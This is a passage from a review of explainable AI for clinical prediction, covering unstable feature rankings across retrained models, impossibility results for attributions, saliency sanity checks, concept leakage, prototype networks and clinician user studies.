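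For more general smooth models, Caraker and colleagues prove that versions with opposite rankings also exist near the optimum if the two inputs are equally important at the optimum and any move away from it raises the error. Large neural networks usually violate the second condition because many different sets of weights compute the same function. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that the result extends to very wide networks.

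### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues' main theorem concerns rankings of inputs by their importance. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** whenever a model gives input j more importance than input k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

Suppose that two models in the Rashomon set, f and g, disagree about features j and k, with f giving more importance to j and g giving more to k. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. If that order places j above k, the ranking is not faithful to g. If it places k above j, it is not faithful to f. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

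Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, checked this proof. The central result assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. The proof is very simple, so the important practical question is whether a particular hospital's models meet this assumption, which Lean cannot check. The definition of stability is also strict, so the theorem applies even if 999 models rank urea first and one ranks creatinine first, although a doctor would hardly worry about that one exception.

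If two inputs are interchangeable in the population and the training algorithm treats them alike, each ranks above the other in half of the models. Otherwise, how often the order changes depends on the average difference in their importance and on how much that difference varies between models. If the average difference equals its standard deviation, about 16% of models reverse the order, and if it is twice its standard deviation, about 2% do. Correlation alone is not enough to make a ranking unstable. In the breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 changed places only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important.

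Conditional Shapley values do not generally solve the problem. In the kidney example, they narrowed the gap between the two models, but the models' rankings were still opposite. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem also covers conditional values if the two inputs have equal causal effects and equivalent positions in the causal structure. The theorem allows rankings with ties, such as those DASH produces, and partial rankings that keep only the orderings that all good models share.

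The theorem concerns global rankings. Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions for single patients are at least as unstable on average, if the effect of retraining is roughly independent of the patient. But the theorem reveals little about heatmaps. Two heatmaps can rank thousands of pixels inside a tumour differently and still mark the same tumour, which is what a radiologist cares about.

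### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs by training 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of larger ones.

These percentages include every dataset with at least one unstable pair of inputs, even if both inputs rank near the bottom. A dataset with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, which partly explains why almost all the larger datasets counted as unstable. But 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair, so the researchers call 68% a lower bound. They give two different figures for the survey's power to detect instability, 32% and 60%. They also report instability in six of nine health datasets, but one of the nine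 is about software defects.

All the models in the survey were boosted decision trees, but Caraker and colleagues also trained neural networks on the breast cancer data. For the networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of inputs were unstable, compared with 162 for boosted trees. To check whether SHAP's sampling was responsible, they explained a single network 20 times with different background patients. Only 47 pairs were unstable, and only 18 with a larger background sample. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks. The breast cancer dataset has only 569 samples, so this fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that retraining matters more than SHAP's randomness on small datasets.

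The count for retraining is probably somewhat too high, because each new seed also changed which patients were in the training and test sets. When the researchers kept these sets fixed for the boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

### What an attribution can reveal about one model

Another impossibility result applies even if nobody retrains the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues consider methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. The first, which they call completeness, is that the attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline prediction. This sense of completeness is unrelated to ranking every pair. The second property is that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

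If the models can be as flexible as neural networks, such attributions can provably be no better than random guessing for some questions about how a model behaves near a patient's values, such as whether a slightly higher value would raise the predicted risk.

Even a model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose the input and the model's score are both 0 at the baseline and both 1 for the patient. The attribution must then be 1, whether the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 or climbs to 2 halfway and then falls to 1. Yet a slightly higher input would raise the patient's score in the first case and lower it in the second.

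Averaging over retrained models would not help, because each model's attribution already lacks this information. A developer can easily get it by entering the slightly higher value and seeing what the model predicts. Caraker and colleagues' theorem concerns a different problem, which is that two models could still rank the inputs differently even if each attribution fully described its own model.

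### Should a heatmap depend on the network?

Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, demand full independence from the model, writing that a saliency map "should only depend on the input image". One of their tasks is to detect foreign objects, such as clips and buttons, that hide part of a chest X-ray. They count how often the brightest point of a map falls on or near an object that experts have marked, and compare this hit rate between two architectures. The hit rates were 85.1% and 85.0% with one version of their preferred method, NormGrad, but 54.5% and 77.1% with Grad-CAM.

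Two networks can have the same hit rate and still produce different maps. Suppose one network's maps are right for X-rays 1 to 60 out of 100 and another's are right for X-rays 41 to 100. Both have a hit rate of 60%, so the difference between their hit rates is zero, but the two networks are both right for only 20 X-rays.

If a map depended only on the image, it would stay the same even when the network had learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the maps from before and after. A map that hardly changes cannot explain what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, which follows only positive signals back through the network, failed this test, while Grad-CAM passed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that some maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple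 filter that outlines the shapes in an image. An edge detector would meet Ozer and colleagues' demand, since its output doesn't depend on the network, but it would explain nothing about a diagnosis.

NormGrad's explanations are not literally independent of the trained model. When Ozer and colleagues randomised all the weights, the hit rate of one version fell from 85.3% to 15.3%. They treat the improvement after training as a strength of the method, which makes sense only if the map should depend on the network.

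Sigut and colleagues ran the same test on their glaucoma networks, and all nine methods passed. They then used a second test from Adebayo and colleagues, retraining the networks with randomised labels for half the images. For two methods, Guided Backpropagation and ScoreCAM, the maps from the original and retrained networks still had median correlations of about 0.5 or more in some architectures. The researchers excluded both methods from the rest of the study.

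### True to the model or true to the data

The two demands conflict only if an explanation has a single purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues distinguish two purposes for Shapley values. An explanation that is true to the model shows which inputs the model uses, while one that is true to the data shows which inputs carry information about the outcome, even if the model ignores some of them. They found that the first kind worked better for a credit model, where applicants want to know what would change their score, and the second for biology, where researchers want to know which genes matter.

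The distinction also applies to heatmaps. A map that accurately reflects the network has to change when the network's weights are randomized, and it may change after retraining. A button on an X-ray, however, is in the same place whichever network is used. If a technician only wants to find the button, maps from different good networks should agree, and the right test is to compare them with the expert's marks. A map that passes this test is useful as a detector but may still be wrong about how the network made its decision.

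Brankovic and colleagues' study shows how easily the two purposes get mixed up. They checked whether the top factor in each explanation matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm. With SHAP, the match was 69% for the neural network and 48% for the decision trees. But for the trees, the top factor was often an administrative one, such as length of stay, which can never trigger an alarm. When they excluded these cases, between 75% and 80% of explanations matched for every combination of model and method. The excluded explanations may have accurately described a model that relied on length of stay, and they counted as errors only because the test compared them with the patient's deterioration.

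No single model can provide an explanation that is fully true to the data. Even conditional Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues recommend for that purpose, depend on the model's predictions. A researcher making a claim about a disease therefore has to examine many good models and state how they were chosen, because Bensmail's gene lists changed with the tuning grid. A doctor who asks why a network flagged a patient needs an explanation of that network, and that explanation may change after the next software update.

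## Are built-in explanations stable, faithful and as accurate?

A model whose own computation is the explanation should show a doctor most directly why it flagged a patient. Rudin's case for such models relies on two assumptions, that they predict about as well as opaque models and that their explanations mean what they appear to mean. Researchers have tested both, though often on photographs of birds instead of medical data. They have paid much less attention to whether a built-in explanation remains stable when the model is retrained.

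### Accuracy on patient records

Readable models do well on patient records. Suttaket and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 282 comparisons that found no evidence that deep learning predicts clinical outcomes better than logistic regression. They attribute this partly to limited data. A hospital database usually covers a few hundred thousand patients, few of whom have the disease in question, while a translation network is trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs.

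The review also gives reason to expect additive models to perform well, because logistic regression is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. With enough data to fit the curves, a more flexible additive model should perform at least as well as logistic regression. It should perform clearly worse than a deep network only where the effect of one input depends on several others.

More detailed explanations may make a model somewhat less accurate. Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues (*Use of Attention Maps to Enrich Discriminability in Deep Learning Prediction Models*, 2024) predicted death within a year from ten years of primary care records of 500,000 older people in Catalonia. They started with a recurrent network without attention, then built three more detailed versions. One gave each year a weight, another weighted years and inputs separately, and the last weighted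 every input in every year.

Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.89 for the two simplest networks, and 0.86 and 0.85 for the best versions of the two more detailed ones. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.002 for the simple networks and at least 0.07 for the detailed ones. Four runs at 0.89 and one at 0.71 would give almost the same average and standard deviation as the detailed networks had. These networks may have matched the simple ones in most runs and occasionally failed to train properly.

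A family doctor on the research team found the detailed attention maps more clinically plausible, but this is one person's opinion of the team's own work. A plausible map can also be unfaithful to how the model makes its predictions.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) added an attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent network for hospital records, and concluded that it did not harm the network's predictions. Accuracy in predicting the length of a hospital stay was 58.6% without the layer and 58.2% with it. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a rare emergency, the F1 score fell from 0.17 to 0.06, although a measure that does not depend on the chosen cut-off hardly changed. The network is opaque with or without the layer, so the result does not show that a fully readable model would predict as well.

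### Accuracy on images

Mirai is an opaque network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) tested it on mammograms in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai predicted a low risk every time, even when the image contained a lesion that needed attention, so it evidently relies on differences between the two breasts.

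They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, on this principle. It uses the same kind of convolutional layers, finds the place where the left and right breasts differ most in each of two views, and averages the two differences. The AUCs were:

| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

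All three differences in performance are statistically significant, although Donnelly and colleagues call the models' performance similar. Relative to the 0.5 expected from guessing, AsymMirai's advantage is 15% to 24% smaller than Mirai's. The comparison also favours AsymMirai, which was trained on other patients from the same hospital system, while Mirai was trained elsewhere.

Opaque models have trouble in new hospitals too. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on Mexican women and found a C-index, a measure similar to the AUC, of only 0.63. It was 0.55 for images from one of the two makes of mammography machine. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Mirai and AsymMirai on image layers they had trained with 821,326 mammograms, and report strong performance on outside datasets. Better opaque layers may therefore help readable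 models as well.

Prototype networks came closer to opaque ones in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, where Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) compared three of them with ConvNext, the opaque network on which they had built all three. They used whole mammograms, a harder task than IAIA-BL's, which starts from images already cropped around a mass. The AUCs, as percentages averaged over three random seeds, were:

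| Dataset | ConvNext | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 80 | 77 | 79 | 75 |
| VinDr-Mammo | 83 | 79 | 81 | 78 |
| CMMD | 84 | 83 | 86 | 81 |

BRAIxProtoPNet++ nearly matched ConvNext overall, but it adds an opaque network that processes the whole image and trains the prototype component partly to imitate that network. Its accuracy therefore does not show how accurate prototypes would be alone. PIP-Net, which uses far fewer prototypes and is the easiest of the three to read, lost three to five points. In every case, the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

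Recent papers on concept models report better results. Khan and colleagues found that MedCORE was more accurate than opaque networks on skin lesions (89.2%), breast ultrasound (96.1%) and diabetic eye disease (84.3%). These figures also come from the collections used for training, so they are weak evidence of accuracy at a new hospital. Dagnaw and colleagues compared DCG-Net only with other concept models, so we don't know how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. High accuracy can also be a warning sign in a concept model, since the findings may contain more information than their names suggest.

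### What the design guarantees

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, apply a list of twelve properties of a good explanation, all of which begin with "co". Six concern the explanation's content:

| Property | Meaning | In a prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | It matches the model's computation | Holds by design, except for the pictures of the prototypes |
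| Completeness | It covers the model's behaviour | Covers the output, but omits the convolutional layers |
| Consistency | It stays the same after retraining | Needs testing |
| Continuity | It stays the same when the image changes slightly | Needs testing |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes one outcome from another | Holds by design |
| Covariate complexity | Each prototype stands for one recognisable thing | Needs testing |

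The other six are compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. They concern the explanation's size, its presentation, and how well it fits the user's needs and knowledge.

"Interpretable by design" therefore guarantees only some of these properties. For example, a concept bottleneck ensures that the diagnosis depends on a unit labelled "bone spurs", but that unit may also represent other features, or may not represent bone spurs at all.

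### Hidden information in concept bottlenecks

Concept leakage occurs when a unit carries information that its finding does not contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage from the diagnosis and leakage from other findings. For the diagnosis, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the condition

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true finding, Ĉ the network's estimate of it and Y the diagnosis. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another.

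Suppose that bone spurs are equally common in severe and mild arthritis, and that a network gives these scores for spurs:

| | Severe arthritis | Mild arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Spurs present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Spurs absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network correctly classifies every patient as having spurs or not. But scores of 0.9 and 0.3 always mean severe arthritis, while scores of 0.7 and 0.1 always mean mild arthritis. If half the patients have severe arthritis, the true finding provides 0 bits of information about severity, while the score provides 1 bit, enough to determine it completely.

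A radiologist who sees 0.9 cannot tell that the value carries a hidden signal. Corrections also become unreliable. If the radiologist confirms the spurs by entering 1, the hidden signal disappears, and the predicted severity could become wrong even though the entry is correct. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that accurate findings do not rule out leakage, and that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance.

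*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage from the label in four types of concept model on synthetic benchmarks. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, while concept embedding models, which represent each finding by a list of numbers, scored 0.098. The result suggests that hidden information may partly explain why these models often match the accuracy of opaque networks.

One type of model had a leakage score of only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

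These measurements used a single training run. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and left real datasets to future work. Hospitals do not yet have an established way to check a medical model for leakage.

### Repairs for leakage

The simplest fix is to train the two parts of the model separately. According to Zhang and colleagues, joint training often gives the best accuracy but lets findings drift from their meanings, while independent training best preserves those meanings but tends to be less accurate. Sequential training falls in between. It reduces leakage because the network learns the findings without being rewarded for predicting the diagnosis.

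Developers can also round each score to 0 or 1 before the diagnosis. In the spurs example, this would remove all the hidden information, but also any real uncertainty. A doubtful spur at 0.55 would count as much as an obvious one at 0.99.

Another approach is to supply the findings that the model lacks, so that hiding information in the others improves its predictions less. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, using records of 1,953 intensive care patients. ARDS is a severe form of lung failure that doctors often fail to record. The team started with findings from laboratory values and other structured data, then used a language model to extract more findings, such as pneumonia or heart failure, from the clinical notes. Performance improved by 8% to 10%.

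Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are less prone to leakage because their writers did not know the study's labels. However, the expert who assigned the labels read the free-text notes, X-ray reports and heart scan reports, which are largely the same documents. One added finding is the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS, which is close to the answer. Measured leakage from the diagnosis barely differed between the models. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the notes contain the diagnosis than that the repair works.

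*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that some models let extra information from the image reach the diagnosis through a separate path, and that removing this path can greatly reduce accuracy. If the listed findings cannot determine the diagnosis, an accurate model needs other information too. Sending that information through a separate path at least allows the findings to keep their stated meanings. Developers could then report how much of the score came through this path, so that a doctor would know how much of the prediction the findings explain.

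### Prototypes that match for reasons people cannot see

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They trained the network to recognise birds, then changed each pixel in selected patches by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach of the bird in the altered image, with a very high similarity score. The network still classified the species correctly.

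That experiment needed noise designed to fool the network, which a hospital would rarely encounter. In their other, more realistic experiment, they saved the training images of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when images come from several sources. When they showed the network uncompressed images of those species, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply, although compressed and uncompressed images look almost the same to people. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, and the displayed prototypes did not reveal this.

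One hospital might supply most of the cancer scans and another most of the healthy ones. A network could then match tumours partly by the first hospital's scanner settings while displaying a convincing pair of tumours. Hoffmann and colleagues think this problem is more serious for medical images than for pictures of birds, because people are worse at noticing an odd match in medical images. Training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

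Nauta and Seifert describe a related test in which researchers cropped or rotated bird images. ProtoPNet found different prototypes in the altered images, some from other species, while ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, found the same ones. The difference matters for mammograms because a technician never positions the breast exactly the same way twice.

To test medical prototypes, Pathak and colleagues took the ten training images that best matched each prototype and called it relevant if at least one of the ten matching patches covered the centre of a marked lesion. Even by this generous standard, only 28% to 36% of prototypes were relevant. Others showed normal tissue, the chest muscle or the black background, and still had weight in the decision. Many relevant prototypes were also impure, meaning that one might match both a mass and a group of calcifications.

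The explanations were also long. For an average image, ProtoPNet combined 398 active prototypes, more than any radiologist would check, while PIP-Net combined 27. Although both networks are equally "interpretable by design", only PIP-Net could be of much practical use.

Several methods address the gap between how a network measures similarity and how people judge it. The one with the best medical evidence trains the network on images with the relevant regions marked, as in IAIA-BL, for which a radiologist marked 30 images. Other designs display several patches for each prototype, so that people can see what the patches have in common, or show how colour contributed to a match. *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers, still describes the gap as unresolved.

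### Does attention explain a prediction?

In RETAIN and similar networks, attention weights are part of the explanation. Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues trace the dispute over whether these weights count as an explanation to the lack of an agreed definition of the term. The weights qualify if an explanation only has to show a step in the computation, because the network multiplies by them, but they may not qualify if it has to show which inputs affected the prediction.

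Attention weights can emphasize different visits and still give the same prediction. Suppose a patient has the same diagnosis codes at two visits, and the network represents both visits by the number 2. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2, and swapping the weights also gives 2. A visit can also get a high weight but have no effect on the output of the later layers.

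One way around this is to multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. A visit with a weight of 0.7 and a derivative of 0.1 then scores 0.07, while a visit with a weight of 0.3 and a derivative of 0.9 scores 0.27. The second visit receives less attention but affects the output more. Fan and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which Chefer and two colleagues developed for transformers.

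Their benchmark uses PyHealth, an open software library, and MIMIC-IV hospital records. It covers three tasks (predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis) and three networks, two of which have attention. To score an explanation, Fan and colleagues removed the inputs it ranked as important and recorded the fall in the predicted probability, C. They then did the same with the inputs it ranked as unimportant to get a second fall, S. The score is

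C × (1 − S)

so an explanation does well if removing its important inputs matters a lot and removing the rest matters little. With falls of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the score is 0.45.

| Method | Beat Integrated Gradients | Beat a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
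| DeepLIFT | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The counts are numbers of task and network combinations. Gradient-weighted attention has only six because it needs a network with attention. GIM and DeepLIFT are both variations on derivatives. Three published methods sometimes did worse than picking inputs at random.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention explains predictions well if researchers use it properly. Attention beat Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons, but this is weak evidence that it is better, since a method that was no better would win at least four about a third of the time. Speed is a clearer advantage, as attention is about 15 times as fast as Integrated Gradients. They estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME.

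However, the benchmark does not settle the dispute over built-in attention, because it did not test raw attention weights, which are what a doctor sees in an attention map. The best-performing method multiplies these weights by derivatives after training, so it is a post-hoc explanation that needs an attention layer. The test also has a weakness, because a record with its important inputs removed may not resemble any real patient, and the network's output for it may then mean little.

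### Retraining prototypes and concepts

Published "stability" scores for prototypes usually describe a single trained network and don't measure whether its prototypes would change with retraining. *OPAL* (2026), a prototype network for images, scored 75.9 for stability and 50.5 for consistency on photographs of birds. Stability here means that a prototype still matches the same body part after the researchers add noise to the image, and consistency means that it matches the same part in different birds of one species. Both measures are useful, and removing two components of the design lowered them markedly while reducing accuracy only slightly.

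Nauta and Seifert found only a few comparisons between training runs, none of them medical. In one, classes in a network called ProtoPool shared prototypes in nearly the same way across runs. This is some evidence that the network's structure is stable, but runs with the same sharing pattern could still learn different prototypes.

The closest test on health data used wearable sensors. *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) trained prototypes of pulse and movement signals from ten random seeds and plotted them. The clusters had nearly identical shapes and positions across seeds. However, the plots were compared by eye, and the prototypes summarise common patterns in the signals without reference to a diagnosis. A diagnostic network has more freedom in which prototypes it learns, because it needs only enough to separate the classes.

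For mammograms, the variation between Pathak and colleagues' three seeds is indirect evidence of how stable the explanations are. PIP-Net's AUC on CBIS-DDSM varied by about two points, but its number of prototypes averaged 90 with a standard deviation of 83. One run kept 48, so another must have kept roughly 200. The share of relevant prototypes in ProtoPNet averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Similarly accurate runs therefore gave explanations of very different length and quality. No medical study seems to have checked how many prototypes recur from one run to another.

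Concept bottlenecks have an advantage here because radiologists' labels fix what each unit should represent. "Bone spurs" should mean much the same after retraining, provided that little other information leaks into that unit. The labels don't fix how much weight each finding gets, however. Bone spurs and a narrowed joint tend to occur together in arthritis, so one run might give more weight to the spurs and the next to the narrowing. Dagnaw and colleagues trained DCG-Net with three seeds to measure the spread in its performance, and could have compared its concept weights across those runs with little extra work. That comparison also seems to be missing from the medical literature.

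A built-in explanation can change between visits even if the model isn't retrained. Donnelly and colleagues followed 10,001 women with repeated mammograms and recorded where AsymMirai found the greatest difference between the breasts. The highlighted window stayed in nearly the same place, moving by at most 40% of its size, in only 549 women. Among the 183 of them with enough follow-up, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for all patients.

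If the breasts have no real asymmetry, the greatest difference between them is probably noise, and its location will change from year to year. A radiologist could therefore take a window that moves between years as a reason not to rely on the score. However, the subgroup is small and the 40% limit seems to have come from the same data, so the figure of 0.92 needs to be confirmed on other patients.

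### How additive curves trade effects

Additive models avoid leakage and the similarity gap because their inputs are the laboratory values themselves. Their curves can still change when developers retrain the models. Bensmail's 10,000 logistic regressions were all readable, but they differed in which genes mattered most.

The additive model for the kidney patient shows how this happens. Its urea curve was flat at −0.4 up to a value of 0.5 and then rose by 2 points per unit, and its creatinine curve was the line 0.8c. Now add 0.4u to the urea curve and subtract 0.4c from the creatinine curve:

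| | Original curves | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Urea's contribution, visit 1 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Creatinine's contribution, visit 1 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Predicted risk, visit 1 | 35% | 35% |
| Predicted risk, visit 2 | 17% | 13% |

At visit 1, the main factor changes from creatinine to urea while the risk stays the same. The general rule changes too, because low urea values make no difference in the first curve, while risk rises across the whole range in the second. With a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, switching versions changes the score by less than 0.25 (roughly 6 percentage points at a risk of 35%) for about two patients in three. A small dataset would not reliably show which version was better.

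The data determine some features of a curve better than others. If urea and creatinine follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the creatinine curve can reproduce all but a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in a straight-line change to the urea curve. For a U-shaped change, that share is 1 − ρ⁴. With ρ = 0.8, the shares are 36% and 59%, so the data give more protection against a false U-shape than against a false slope. Sudden jumps and bends are even harder to reproduce. In the example, the bend at 0.5 remains after the trade between the curves, and the dip at 332 in the intensive care model would probably remain after a similar trade. Doctors should therefore trust a curve's sharp features more than its overall steepness.

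The remedies that Agarwal and colleagues built into neural additive models are only partial. Switching off inputs at random should make runs agree more, but the resulting even split of the effect fits the data no better than any other split. Plotting many runs together shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Developers can also report the combined effect, which the data determine much better. For example, once urea is above 0.5, a patient whose urea and creatinine both rise by one unit gains 2.8 points in either version of the model.

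## Do general or built-in explanations help clinicians?

Even a faithful, stable explanation might not help clinicians make better decisions. Researchers test this by showing clinicians a series of cases, varying the AI's advice and explanation, and counting the correct diagnoses.

### Heatmaps and biased models

One hope is that explanations will help doctors recognize when they are using a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI predictions to establish a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). Six came with predictions,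 some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions, and 231 did not.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model and heatmaps than with no AI. This gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by about 9 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant.

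Heatmaps may have been the wrong kind of explanation for exposing a model's bias. A bias is part of the model's general rule, and a clinician who sees one heatmap per patient has to infer that rule from a few examples. Suppose a model raises the predicted risk of pneumonia for everyone over 80. An additive model's age curve would show a jump at 80, while a heatmap shows only where in each chest image the model found its evidence. No group in the experiment saw anything like this curve, so the results count against heatmaps as a safeguard but don't test general explanations.

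### Skin diagnosis by doctors and lay people

Clinicians diagnosed skin disease best when they saw only the AI's prediction, according to Zewe's August 2026 MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The report covers *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, argues for validation over explanation. The detailed figures in the study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), support a weaker claim than the one in the MIT News report.

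Participants received one of four kinds of advice at random. Everyone saw a prediction with a confidence level. Three of the groups also saw a post-hoc explanation, which was either a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written justification by the language model GPT-4V.

The 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Accuracy changed by the following percentage points once people saw the advice:

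| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written justification made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right, and when the AI was wrong, it reduced correct answers significantly more than the bare prediction did. People given the justification still had the most correct answers overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, although the totals did not differ significantly. On these figures, the justification would lead to more correct answers than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted to each case in the same way. Whether a persuasive explanation helps in an experiment therefore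 depends partly on how many AI errors the researchers included. Counting correct answers also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. When they worked unaided, their first answer was right in 11.5% of cases. This rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written justification. The news report describes this 8-point gap, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The data are compatible with the justification being anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better than the prediction alone.

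Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But the doctors started at 11.5%, so they had very little accuracy to lose, whereas the lay people started at 69.7%. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving 320 medical students the same task. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. But low starting accuracy distorts this measure too, because someone with an 11.5% chance of recognising the disease in each of two photographs would miss both 78% of the time without any influence from the AI.

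The timing of the AI's advice may matter more than its format. When doctors saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, the share of deferential doctors rose most with written justifications, by 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The justifications did improve how well doctors' confidence matched their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

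Written explanations have done better elsewhere. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved the physicians' accuracy by 7.2% over the model's standard output, though the groups were small, with 23 and 24 physicians. The language model was explaining its own suggestion, whereas GPT-4V was justifying a different network's prediction. Neither kind of explanation necessarily reflects the computation that produced the diagnosis.

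### Experiments with prototypes and concepts

Three experiments used models with built-in explanations. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network that recognises seizures and similar patterns in recordings of brain activity. Eight medical professionals, none of them experts in reading such recordings, classified 100 samples twice, two weeks apart. A randomly chosen group had the AI's help the first time, and the others had it the second time. Average accuracy was 71% with help and 47% without it, and the average decision took 32 seconds with help and 25 seconds without it. The help combined a prediction with a matching prototype, and nobody saw the prediction alone, so the prototypes may have contributed anything from none to most of the gain in accuracy.

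Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of a model's explanations separately from that of its predictions. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype network's prediction, and then with the prototypes and heatmaps as well. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the prediction and 14.3 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.6).

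Ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the explanation could plausibly have reduced the error by almost 7 days or increased it by almost 4. The researchers also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. Comparing each person's results across stages would probably have given a narrower range.

The study measured reliance with the weight of advice:

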